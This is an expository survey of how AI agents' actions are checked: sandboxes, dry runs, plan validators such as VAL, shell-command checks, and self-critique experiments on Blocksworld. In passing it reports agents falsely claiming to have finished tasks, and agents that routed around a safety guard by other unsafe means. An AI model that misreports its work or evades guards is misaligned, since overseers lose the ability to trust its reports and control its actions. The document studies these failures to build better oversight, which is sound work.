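# Checking AI agents' actions against their environment: tests, dry runs, sandboxes and state inspection

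## Checking an action against the world or against the model's own opinion

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a shell command, a database query or a request to a payment service. Surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to decide its next step. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as having modules for perception, planning, memory, action and feedback. It sorts feedback by whether it comes from the agent itself, an external tool or model, other agents, or people.

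Actions need more checking than answers do, because a mistaken action, such as deleting the wrong file, has already changed something by the time anyone notices it. An operator can check a planned action in two broad ways. The first is to ask a model whether the action looks right. This is called self-critique when the acting model does it itself, in words and with no new information from outside. The second is an environment-grounded check, whose result depends on reading or executing something in the system the agent acts on, or in a copy or formal model of that system. Examples include running a program's tests and looking up which files a folder holds.

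### State, action, effect and verdict

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a framework that fits most of these checks. An agent outputs an action to change a state, and the intended effect defines a target. A verifier inspects the action, and perhaps the state, then allows or refuses the action. If the verifier allows it, an executor carries it out, and the realized effect may or may not match the target.

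Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting the folder `build` inside her project. The agent issues `rm -r build`, a Unix command that deletes the folder `build` and everything in it from the shell's current working directory. The state is the disk together with that working directory. The intended effect is that the project's `build` folder disappears and nothing else changes. The realized effect depends on the working directory, which the command does not specify.

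Althoubi distinguishes three outcomes, and this command can produce any of them. If the shell is in the project directory, the command deletes the right folder and the action succeeds. If the shell is in a directory with no `build`, the command prints an error and deletes nothing. This is a clean failure, because the agent sees the error and can try again. If the shell is in an archive directory that has its own `build`, the command deletes that folder instead. This is a silent failure, because `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent receives the same empty output as it would after deleting the right folder.

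A verifier can make two kinds of error: wrong acceptance, which lets a bad deletion through, and wrong rejection, which blocks a deletion that would have been fine. (The literature uses "false positive" for both, depending on whether a "positive" is a good action or a bad one.) A sound verifier never accepts an action that breaks the stated rules, but it can accept a harmful action that those rules don't cover. For example, if the rule is that the agent may delete nothing outside the project directory, a verifier that works out the full path of each target can be sound, but it will still accept the deletion of the project's source code. A verifier that refuses everything is also sound but, as Althoubi notes, it is trivially safe and useless, so the rate of wrong rejection has to appear beside the rate of wrong acceptance.

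A verifier may also abstain. If it lacks permission to read the directory, for example, it has no grounds for either verdict. The gate, the rule that turns verdicts into permission or refusal, then determines whether the action proceeds. In Althoubi's framework, abstention either lets the action through or raises a non-blocking warning. For a deletion without a backup, an operator might well prefer to treat abstention as refusal.

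Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, puts a number on what a verdict is worth. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is correct, β the probability that the verifier accepts a correct action, and α the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. Bayes' rule then gives

odds that an accepted action is correct = *p*/(1 − *p*) × β/α.

An agent that is right nine times in ten starts with odds of 9 to 1. If a verifier accepts 95% of correct actions (β) and 5% of incorrect ones (α), its acceptance multiplies those odds by 19, to 171 to 1, or a probability of about 99.4%. If α is zero, every accepted action is correct. If α equals β, the verdict gives no information and the odds don't change. The formula assumes that, given whether the action is correct, the verifier's errors are independent of the proposer's. A model reviewing its own work is unlikely to meet that assumption. If it proposed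 `rm -r build` because of a mistaken belief about the working directory, it would judge the command by the same belief.

### Before execution, in a copy, or afterwards

It is usually easiest to check an action before it runs. Software around the agent can intercept `rm -r build`, look up the shell's working directory, work out the full path and compare it with the one the user named. Althoubi favors checking at this point, arguing that later checks tend to miss silent failures: a test passes if it does not cover the damaged region, a reviewing model can overlook a subtly wrong edit, and no person can audit every action of a fast agent. An early check will sometimes block a good action, but the agent can recover from that. The argument holds only as far as the software can work out the effect from the command and the local environment, which is easy for a path and much harder for a long program.

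Some effects show only when the action runs. The operator can then run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and compare the copy before and after. For the folder, the comparison would list every file that disappeared. But the copy has to match the original in whatever affects the action's result. If the sandbox's shell starts in the project directory while the live shell is in the archive, the test will show a correct deletion even though the live command would run in the archive.

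The agent, or a separate program, can also check an action after it has taken real effect, by reading the state again and comparing it with the postcondition, the condition that should hold once the work is complete. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that, across 144 matched pairs of runs, checking the postcondition reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on a pooled utility scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). The effect was larger, 0.52 across 27 pairs, on tasks the agent had only partly completed. A GPT model showed no gain because it already reported its results cautiously enough to avoid these errors. In the folder example, such a check comes too late to save the archive, but it stops the agent from basing further steps on a false belief and alerts somebody to look for a backup.

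A check on single actions is weaker than a check on the task, wherever it is placed. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of the interfaces through which language-model agents control robots, reporting failed actions back to the agent lowered the share of failed episodes in which it claimed completion from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75.0% but did not improve task success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights a more drastic result from a study of agents that handle transactions. A guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. For example, an agent that cannot run `rm -r build` can empty the folder with a different command. The result comes from that one study, and Dantas and colleagues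 call for a replication.

### Facts that are missing from the context

A language model judges an action using only its trained weights and its context, the text in front of it at that moment. Self-critique can use this material to detect a contradiction, recall what a command does, or catch a slip in a calculation, but it cannot add to the material. Suppose nothing in the agent's transcript indicates the shell's working directory. The critic then reads the same text whether the shell is in the project or in the archive, so it is equally likely to approve in either case. In Aksu's terms, α equals β on this question, and the critic's verdict does not change the odds, however capable the critic is. Running `pwd`, which prints the working directory, settles the question. A good critic may detect that the directory is missing from its context and request `pwd`, but the check then becomes environment-grounded.

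Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested the contrast directly. They kept the agent fixed and varied only what its evaluator could see. The agent worked in cycles on an open-ended task, and a simulated user, which the agent could not reach, supplied the true measure of success. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured change was zero or negative. A strong judge that read the whole artifact, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts was also unreliable. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% were real regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a control task, where the artifact itself showed whether the work had succeeded, the same judge accepted no regressions. This was a pilot with a single agent, and the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The control task makes the result persuasive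 because the judge stayed the same and only the location of the evidence changed.

Other comparisons have found similar results. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a program that reads the exact state of desktop applications with a language-model judge on 120 tasks. The program matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge on 95. Judges err partly because they take an agent's confident closing message as evidence that the work is complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found this on AppWorld, a suite of everyday app tasks whose databases record what happened. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, the agent claimed success and the database contradicted it in 75.8% of failures.

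### What a test cannot judge

Checks against the environment are weak at judging whether an action serves the user's purpose. Althoubi states that his verifier does not see the model's intent or judge whether the intended change is the right one. It checks only whether the action as written can take effect validly and unambiguously. Suppose the user had mentioned, twenty messages earlier, that a colleague would be copying files out of `build` until Friday. The path and permissions are correct, and the deletion would succeed in any sandbox, so only a check that uses the conversation could catch the problem. In self-critique, the model can compare the action with the request and the earlier remark, and assess whether deleting this folder is a sensible way to free space. A test can do this only if someone has already written the requirement into it.

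Some systems combine the two for this reason. In *CARE* (2026), a guard for shell commands, a static check raises warnings and a language-model judge can overturn them, as it did for a harmless deployment from one machine to another. The judge is separate from the acting model, so this is not strictly self-critique, but it relies on the same ability to interpret a situation.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared a judge that read only the record of what the agent did and said with one that read only the state it left behind. Of 127 harms in three test environments, both judges caught 66, the state judge alone caught 33, the record judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18. In their example of a harm visible only in the state, an agent mails a slide deck to exactly the group the user named. The record looks routine,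 but the group's membership list contains an outside address. In eight of the ten harms that only the record judge caught, the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused but left the environment unchanged. The state judge also raised more false alarms, 14 on 86 harmless episodes compared with 6 for the record judge.

On the computer-use episodes, a single judge with both sources missed more of the harm than the state-only judge and made about half as many tool calls (12.6 against 24.1 on average). Setia and colleagues therefore recommend two separate judges and an alarm whenever either one flags harm.

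Agents often fail to use evidence they already have. *RUIBench* found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with the agent claiming completion. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognized 70.2% and 80.9% of those false claims, respectively. The agents had mostly not looked again before making them. When agents write and run their own tests, they rely partly on the environment and partly on the model's opinion, because the environment produces the result but the model chooses what to run and how to read it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) points out that a pass may mean either that the solution is correct or that the agent's check missed an error. People check whether a file has been deleted more or less out of habit, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that designers have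 to build that step into agents.

### History: self-correction in 2023 and since

Several papers from 2023 developed this distinction, using models that are now several generations old. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and revise it using the comments, for up to four rounds. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, with the largest gains in work such as dialogue and rewriting, where graders judged by preference. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on its own mathematics in 94% of cases.

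In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong after each failed attempt and kept it in memory for the next try. In a text-based household game, a common error was that the agent believed it was holding an object it did not have and carried on for many steps. A crude rule triggered reflection when the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions in all. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. The paper also reports gains on programming, where tests provided the feedback.

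In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model checked its answer with a search engine or a code interpreter, wrote a critique based on the results, and corrected the answer. On three question-answering datasets, this raised ChatGPT's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, by 7.7 points. When the model supplied its own evidence instead of using the search engine, the gain was 2.33 points. The score of an older model, text-davinci-003, rose by 5.6 points with the search engine and fell by 0.03 without it.

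In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then tested self-correction without outside feedback, which they named intrinsic self-correction. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 answered 95.5% correctly at first, 91.5% after one round of self-review and 89.0% after two. When the true answers were used to determine when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of performance in practice, because using the true answer prevents the model from changing a correct solution to a wrong one, and anyone who already has the answer does not need the model. *CRITIC* is the more realistic comparison because it uses a search engine, which can be wrong.

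Results for later models are more mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A second look raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, with smaller or mixed gains on other tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found less benefit in 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, conclude that the failures are specific to particular models, prompts and tasks, not a universal inability.

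In the logic problems, the prompt includes the formula, so the model has everything it needs for the check. Checking most actions requires information that isn't in the prompt, such as the shell's working directory, and a better model still lacks that information even though it gets more out of the same text.

### Kinds of environment-grounded check

- A plan validator applies formal rules to a proposed sequence of actions and accepts or rejects it.
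- A static check examines a command or program without running it, against facts such as which tools the machine has.
- A test runs code and compares the result with an expected one.
- A sandbox executes the action in an isolated copy of the environment; a simulator computes the effect from a model of it.
- A dry run is a tool's own report of what an action would change, made without changing it.
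- State inspection reads the actual condition of a system, before or after an action, and leaves it as it was.

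## Block-stacking plans: a plan validator compared with self-critique

Blocksworld is a toy planning problem in which a hand moves lettered blocks around a table until they form a required arrangement. It has been a standard test for planning programs since the 1970s. Its rules are few and exact, so a short program can determine whether a plan is correct. Researchers can then compare that program's result with a language model's assessment of the same plan.

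The hand has four actions. It can pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, and stack a held block on another block. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

### How VAL checks a plan

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the available actions, each with its preconditions (facts that must hold before the action) and effects (facts the action makes true or false). A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. VAL, a plan validator that Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004, takes these two files and a plan, and works through the plan symbolically.

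A state *S* is the set of facts that are currently true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. In Blocksworld, an action *a* can run in *S* if all its preconditions are in *S*. The next state is then

*S′* = (*S* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts that it makes true. A plan is valid if every action can run in the state left by the one before, and the last state contains every goal fact.

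Suppose block C stands on block A, block B is on the table beside them, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B. A model proposes this plan:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Pick up A.
3. Stack A on B.

Unstacking C requires that C is on A, that C is clear and that the hand is empty. All three facts hold, so VAL applies the action's effects, after which the hand holds C and A is clear. Picking up A requires that A is clear, that A is on the table and that the hand is empty. The hand still holds C, so VAL rejects the plan at step 2. *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system built around a validator of this kind, responds to such a rejection by giving the model the number of the failing action, the missing facts and any goals still unmet.

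Putting C down on the table between steps 1 and 2 repairs the plan. All four actions can then run, and the final state contains "A on B". If the model had proposed only "unstack C, put down C, pick up A", every action would have been possible, but VAL would still have rejected the plan because it ends with A in the hand.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

VAL can check a plan in one pass, whereas finding a plan can require searching an enormous number of possible sequences. Many researchers expected language models to be better at criticizing plans than writing them for the same reason. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubted this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, arguing that if a model mostly retrieves approximate matches to text it has seen, a task's computational difficulty should have little effect on how well the model does it.

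Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. Besides Blocksworld, they used Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but misleading names (putting down a block becomes "succumb"). In graph coloring, the model assigns colors to points so that no two connected points share one. In the Game of 24, it combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. According to the published version, the model was GPT-4-0613, so the scores are now out of date.

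In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer, and the software then prompted it separately to judge whether the answer was correct and what was wrong with it. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, the software added the critique to a growing record of attempts and prompted it for another answer. The loop stopped when GPT-4 approved an answer, or after 15 rounds. Other conditions replaced the GPT-4 critic with a sound verifier, using VAL for both kinds of Blocksworld and short programs for the other domains. The verifier either reported only that the answer was wrong or also identified the first error. In the resampling conditions, GPT-4 received no feedback. The software repeated the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer or the software reached the sample limit.

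| Problems solved | Single answer | Self-critique | Verifier, "wrong" only | Verifier, first error | Resampling, 15 samples | Resampling, 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three domains and raised it in Blocksworld, although the plan validator VAL raised it much further. The difference between the domains comes largely from wrong rejections. In a separate test of the critic alone, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings. Typically it picked two points of the same color and claimed they were connected when they were not. A loop with such a critic discards correct answers and ends with whatever the model produces in the last round.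 In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans, so the loop kept most correct plans, and the model got another try at many of the incorrect ones.

### What an approval was worth

Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check 500 Blocksworld plans, of which 155 were valid and 345 were invalid. It accepted 131 of the valid plans and 64 of the invalid ones, so about a third of the plans it accepted (64 of 195, or 33%) were invalid.

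Aksu's formula gives the same result. The probability β of accepting a valid plan was 131/155, or 0.85, and the probability α of accepting an invalid one was 64/345, or 0.19. An acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a plan was valid by about 4.6, from 0.45 to 2.05, which is useful evidence but a weak basis for acting on the plan. VAL accepts no plan that is invalid under the rules in its files, so its α is zero with respect to those rules.

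The share of wrong acceptances depends on the mix of plans, and the researchers constructed 400 of these 500 themselves. GPT-4 generated the other 100, of which 55 were valid. It accepted 53 of the valid plans and 17 of the 45 invalid ones, so 24% of its acceptances were wrong. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49 wrong acceptances instead of 64, which would make the share 27%. The printed accuracy of 359 out of 500 does not match the counts beside it, which give 412. On any of these figures, roughly a quarter to a third of the accepted plans were invalid.

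GPT-4's explanations were much less accurate than its verdicts. Among 100 plans constructed to contain an impossible action, it rejected 70 but correctly identified the failing action and its unmet preconditions in only 8. Among 100 plans that could run but missed the goal, it rejected 98 and gave the right reason for 12. Even when such a critic correctly rejects a plan, its feedback can lead the planner to repair the wrong step.

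### Resampling with a verifier

Resampling nearly matched detailed critique in most domains, mainly because the sound verifier let the software keep a correct answer whenever one appeared. With 25 samples, resampling beat first-error feedback in every domain except Blocksworld. Its prompts also stayed short because they didn't include earlier failed attempts. Without a verifier, choosing the most common of 15 answers solved only 42% of the Blocksworld problems, hardly more than a single answer did.

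If every problem had the same chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, *k* attempts with a sound verifier would solve a share 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of them. For Blocksworld, with *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 15, that is 99.95%. The actual figure was 68%, so the chances varied widely between problems, with GPT-4 solving some readily and others almost never. Ten more samples added only four percentage points. Resampling helps only with problems for which the model sometimes produces a correct plan.

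In Blocksworld, the content of the feedback did matter. The model solved 87% of the problems with first-error feedback, against 72% with 25 samples and no feedback. One likely reason is that a message such as "the hand is not empty" points to a missing step that the model can insert, whereas recoloring one point in a graph may create a new conflict elsewhere. Each percentage is based on only 100 problems, so differences of a few points, such as 37% against 40% in graph coloring, could easily be due to chance.

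An agent can use resampling for drafts, because a rejected draft costs only computation. It cannot resample deletions on a live disk.

### A critique that walks through the plan

The strongest reply to these results is *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, a 2025 paper by Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 89.3% on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. As in the GPT-4 experiment, the model proposed a plan, criticized it and tried again with its earlier failures in the prompt. It had up to ten rounds of critique, and VAL's only role was to score the final plan.

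The critique prompt, by contrast, had the model carry out what was in effect VAL's procedure in text. It supplied the PDDL domain definition and told the model to go through the actions in order, writing out each action's preconditions, checking them against the current state, and writing down the resulting state. At the end, the model had to declare the plan correct, wrong or short of the goal.

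In one published trace, Gemini's first plan tried to pick up block b2 from the table while b3 was on top of it. Its self-critique found two of that step's preconditions false and rejected the plan. The next two plans also failed on preconditions, and a later one passed. The last critique reached the correct verdict but contained an error that VAL could not make: after the sixth action, its written state included both "b3 is clear" and "b3 is not clear".

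Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt, one after another, and tested the model on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The model solved about 56% of them before any critique.

| Critique prompt | Solved after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Full walk-through with domain definition | 79.5% |
| Without the domain definition | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step instruction | 64.0% |
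| Also without the demand to check each action | 57.5% |

The last version still asked the model to reason step by step, but it produced almost no gain. Stechly and colleagues had seen a similar result when they asked GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict. In Blocksworld, wrong acceptances fell from 64 to 26, but wrong rejections rose from 24 to 37, and the whole loop solved 53% of the problems instead of 55%.

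Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini with the critique templates from the GPT-4 study and one example plan instead of their usual sixteen. On problems in plain English, self-critique raised the score only from 18.5% to 19.2%. On the same problems in PDDL, with step-by-step reasoning in the critique, the score rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the prompt and how the problem was written, rather than from a fixed inability of language models. The better critique also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B gained nothing in Blocksworld.

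The 89.3% result also used voting. Gemini critiqued each plan five times independently, and the majority verdict counted. Without voting, the score was 85.5%. On the problems with three to seven blocks, two votes did about as well as five (84.5% and 84.6%). A tie between two votes counted as a rejection, so the gain probably came from catching wrong acceptances. Five votes took about 14 model calls per problem, compared with about 6 for a single critique.

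The prompt for the 89.3% result included eight worked critiques, and the researchers had made sure that the critiques' verdicts agreed with a PDDL validator. But these examples seem to have contributed little, since the score on the larger problems was 79.7% with them and 79.5% without them.

### The remaining gap to the validator

Bohnet and colleagues also ran the loop with VAL's feedback instead of the model's own, to find out how much the model's errors as a critic hurt its results.

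| Problems solved | No critique | Self-critique | VAL's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% (with voting) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% (with voting) | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

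In logistics problems, trucks and planes deliver packages. The harder set has up to four cities, two places in each city and eight packages. On that set, self-critique achieved most of the improvement that VAL's feedback did, but more than 60% of the problems remained unsolved even with VAL's feedback. The main obstacle was producing a valid plan at all. On the harder Mini-grid problems, where a robot moves through rooms with keys, self-critique achieved less than a third of the improvement that VAL's feedback did.

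The two methods differ more than these scores suggest for anyone who will act on the plan. With VAL in the loop, an unsolved problem ends in a rejection, so the software can stop. With self-critique, failed problems often ended with the model approving an invalid plan, which was its most common error. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, the two methods are only about two points apart in accuracy, which is within the margin of error, but an agent relying on self-critique would start to execute some of the invalid plans.

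### Training a model to judge

A developer can also train a model to be a better critic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two kinds of training for small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One rewarded the model for correct answers, and the other rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right.

Training on answers barely improved the smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training on judgment raised it to 62.3%. This model had 1.5 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave nearly equal results (68.8% and 69.5%, up from 64.5%). Training on judgment also taught the models to solve problems about as well as training on answers did, and with less text. After training on judgment, the largest model averaged 38.4%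 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training on answers, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

This training still needs an external verifier. A rule-based program compared each answer with a known solution, and the model learned to judge from the resulting labels. Once deployed, the model judges without the verifier and may still make errors. The experiments were on mathematics, so they do not show that the same training would close the gap on plans. VAL can serve as the verifier for plans, and *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) used its verdicts as the reward in training.

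Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can learn from short plans to verify longer ones in domains where every effect of an action actually changes the state. In such a domain, a model can determine whether a fact holds by counting the actions that made it true and those that made it false. Blocksworld as described here has this property. For example, picking up a block always turns an empty hand into a full one.

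Many ordinary commands can run without changing anything. The Unix command `rm -f report.txt` deletes the file if it exists and does nothing if it doesn't. Counting creations and deletions can therefore give the wrong answer about whether the file exists, so the checker has to find the last action that affected it. Sarrof and colleagues proved that for some domains of this kind, transformers should not be expected to learn a method that works on longer plans. In their experiments, small models trained on plans of up to 100 actions stayed accurate at 101 to 200 actions in the favorable domains, lost accuracy in a domain with redundant actions, and did no better than chance in one where an action's effects depended on the state. Those models gave a verdict immediately. A model that writes out each state, as Gemini did, can read the latest value of every fact from its own text and may avoid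 the problem, but its critique is much longer.

### Current reasoning models

Newer models plan far better than those in the dispute. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks in eight domains, without access to tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, which had up to 477 blocks. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the 360 tasks.

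These results show how well the models write plans, but are less informative about how well they judge them. A reasoning model may check a draft many times before it answers, but the study scored only the final plan. VAL still decided whether each plan was valid, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 tasks. We don't know how many of those failures the model could have recognized on its own.

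This question matters because of how strong models fail. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks. When they increased the number of towers, the height of the towers and the number of goal blocks together, the model went from perfect plans to invalid ones, without first producing valid plans that were longer than necessary. An operator who watched only the quality of the successful plans would get no warning that the problems were becoming too hard.

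*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on judgment from smaller open models. It tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight planning tasks, including validation. The abilities that validation depends on improved with model size and longer reasoning. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict whether a candidate answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgments were right 50% of the time. The activations therefore contained some information about validity that the stated judgments did not reflect. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) similarly found that models could distinguish valid from invalid actions internally even where their output probabilities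 did not.

### What carries over to agents

The Google DeepMind result shows that a model can be a good critic of its own plans when it is given the rules and the starting state. A Blocksworld prompt supplies both, so the model has every fact that VAL uses and can imitate VAL. A better model or prompt can make the imitation more accurate.

Agents often lack some of the facts, as in the earlier `rm -r build` example, and a validator can lack them too. Suppose someone moves C onto A after the problem file is written, so the file still lists A as clear. The plan "pick up A, stack A on B" is now impossible, but VAL would approve it, and so would a perfect critic working from the same file. The dispute over self-critique is therefore about how reliably a model applies rules to known facts, and it doesn't settle how an agent should get those facts.

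Stechly and colleagues recommend LLM-Modulo, an arrangement that Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed. The language model generates candidate plans, and external verifiers decide which to accept. Where a sound verifier such as VAL exists, its verdict is final. In messier applications, Stechly and colleagues expect that a collection of partial critics will each check what they can, and that a plan will count as verified when they all accept it. Such agreement is weaker than a verdict from VAL because every critic may have missed the same requirement.

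Bohnet and colleagues object that most planning tasks of interest have no perfect verifier. Planning a holiday or scheduling a meeting usually starts with a request in ordinary language, and nobody has written the preconditions in PDDL. Self-critique can be used on such tasks immediately, but an external check requires somebody to first turn the request and the relevant part of the world into a formal model.

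Language models can help with that translation, and the resulting formal pipeline can still improve recent models' results. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a PDDL-based pipeline brought GPT-5.4 to 100% on three of four sets of planning problems and above 90% on the fourth, far ahead of the same model alone. It made practically no difference for Gemini-3-flash, which averaged about 97% with or without it.

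But VAL checks a plan only against the files it receives. If the domain file omits the empty-hand precondition for picking up a block, VAL will accept the faulty three-step plan from the start of this section. If the user wants A on B but the problem file specifies B on A, VAL will approve a plan that builds the wrong tower. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) addresses the second error with a pipeline that accepts a generated problem file only if the file is well formed and fits the domain, a planner solves it, VAL approves the plan, and a language-model critic agrees. The researchers separately compare accepted files with reference versions, because a file can pass all these checks and still describe a different problem.

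One way to test a generated domain file is to check it against plans that are already known to work. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) does this with VAL. If VAL rejects a known-good plan, a precondition or an effect in the file must be wrong, and the error message goes back to the model that wrote the file. This test catches rules that are too strict, but it cannot reveal a missing precondition, because removing a requirement never makes a good plan fail. Finding a missing precondition requires either a plan that should fail or an attempt to run the plan. After the symbolic check, *SCOPE* executes the plan in a simulator and uses the result to correct both the plan and the formal model.

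The starting state must be checked as carefully as the rules. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a precondition only if it is grounded in the environment or follows from facts that are. The model's prediction that a precondition holds is never enough. When the verifier cannot establish a precondition, the system either queries the environment or rejects the plan. As a result, it rejects some good plans and spends time on extra queries.

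## Shell commands and file edits: checks made before anything runs

Nobody has written a PDDL file for a whole working computer, but some preconditions of a shell command are easy to look up. For instance, the program it names must be installed and must accept the command's options. Althoubi used facts like these to build a static check for shell commands, and also built one for code edits.

### How to count silent failures

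Silent failures are hard to count because they raise no error, so a search of an agent's past runs finds only those that caused trouble later. Althoubi avoids this problem by defining the correct result before anything runs. For an edit, he first constructs the file as it should look afterwards, then writes the instruction that should produce it. After a program tries to apply the instruction, he compares the resulting file with the constructed one. If the program changed the file but the two don't match, he counts the edit as a silent failure.

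The experiment on commands is narrower. It fixes in advance whether each command is valid, and then measures how often the verifier's verdict agrees.

### Three checks on a command

Althoubi assembled 9,930 commands for 482 tools on one Linux machine. The 1,986 valid ones came from tldr, a collection of example commands that volunteers maintain. He then introduced four kinds of error, making 1,986 invalid commands with each: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invented long option (such as `--recursve`) and an invented short option (a dash and one letter).

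One of his examples is `grep -rn --colour pat`, which searches the files in a folder for the text "pat". The verifier runs three checks on it:

1. **Syntax.** The command `bash -n` makes the shell parse a command without executing it. A missing quotation mark would fail here.
2. **Program.** The command `which grep` looks for a program of that name. If the agent had typed `grepp`, the search would find nothing.
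3. **Options.** The verifier compares each option with a list that it extracted earlier from grep's help text and manual. The options `-r` and `-n` are on the list. `--colour` is a genuine alternative spelling of `--color`, but the extraction may have missed it, and the verifier would then wrongly reject a good command.

Some tools, such as `git`, have subcommands with different options, so the verifier keeps a separate list of options for each subcommand. It could not extract any options for about 9% of the tools, so it skips the option check for those and allows the command if the other two checks pass.

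| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three, long options only | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks caught every error of their own kind and rejected no valid command. This was close to guaranteed, because Althoubi used `bash -n` and `which` to label the invalid commands and kept only valid examples whose programs were on the machine. The 50% figure also follows from the design, since those two kinds of error make up half of the invalid commands. In a live session, the two checks can make mistakes, because `which` doesn't detect aliases (user-defined names for commands) and `bash -n` rejects a fragment that the agent means to complete in its next step. Althoubi recommends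 that the verifier abstain in such cases.

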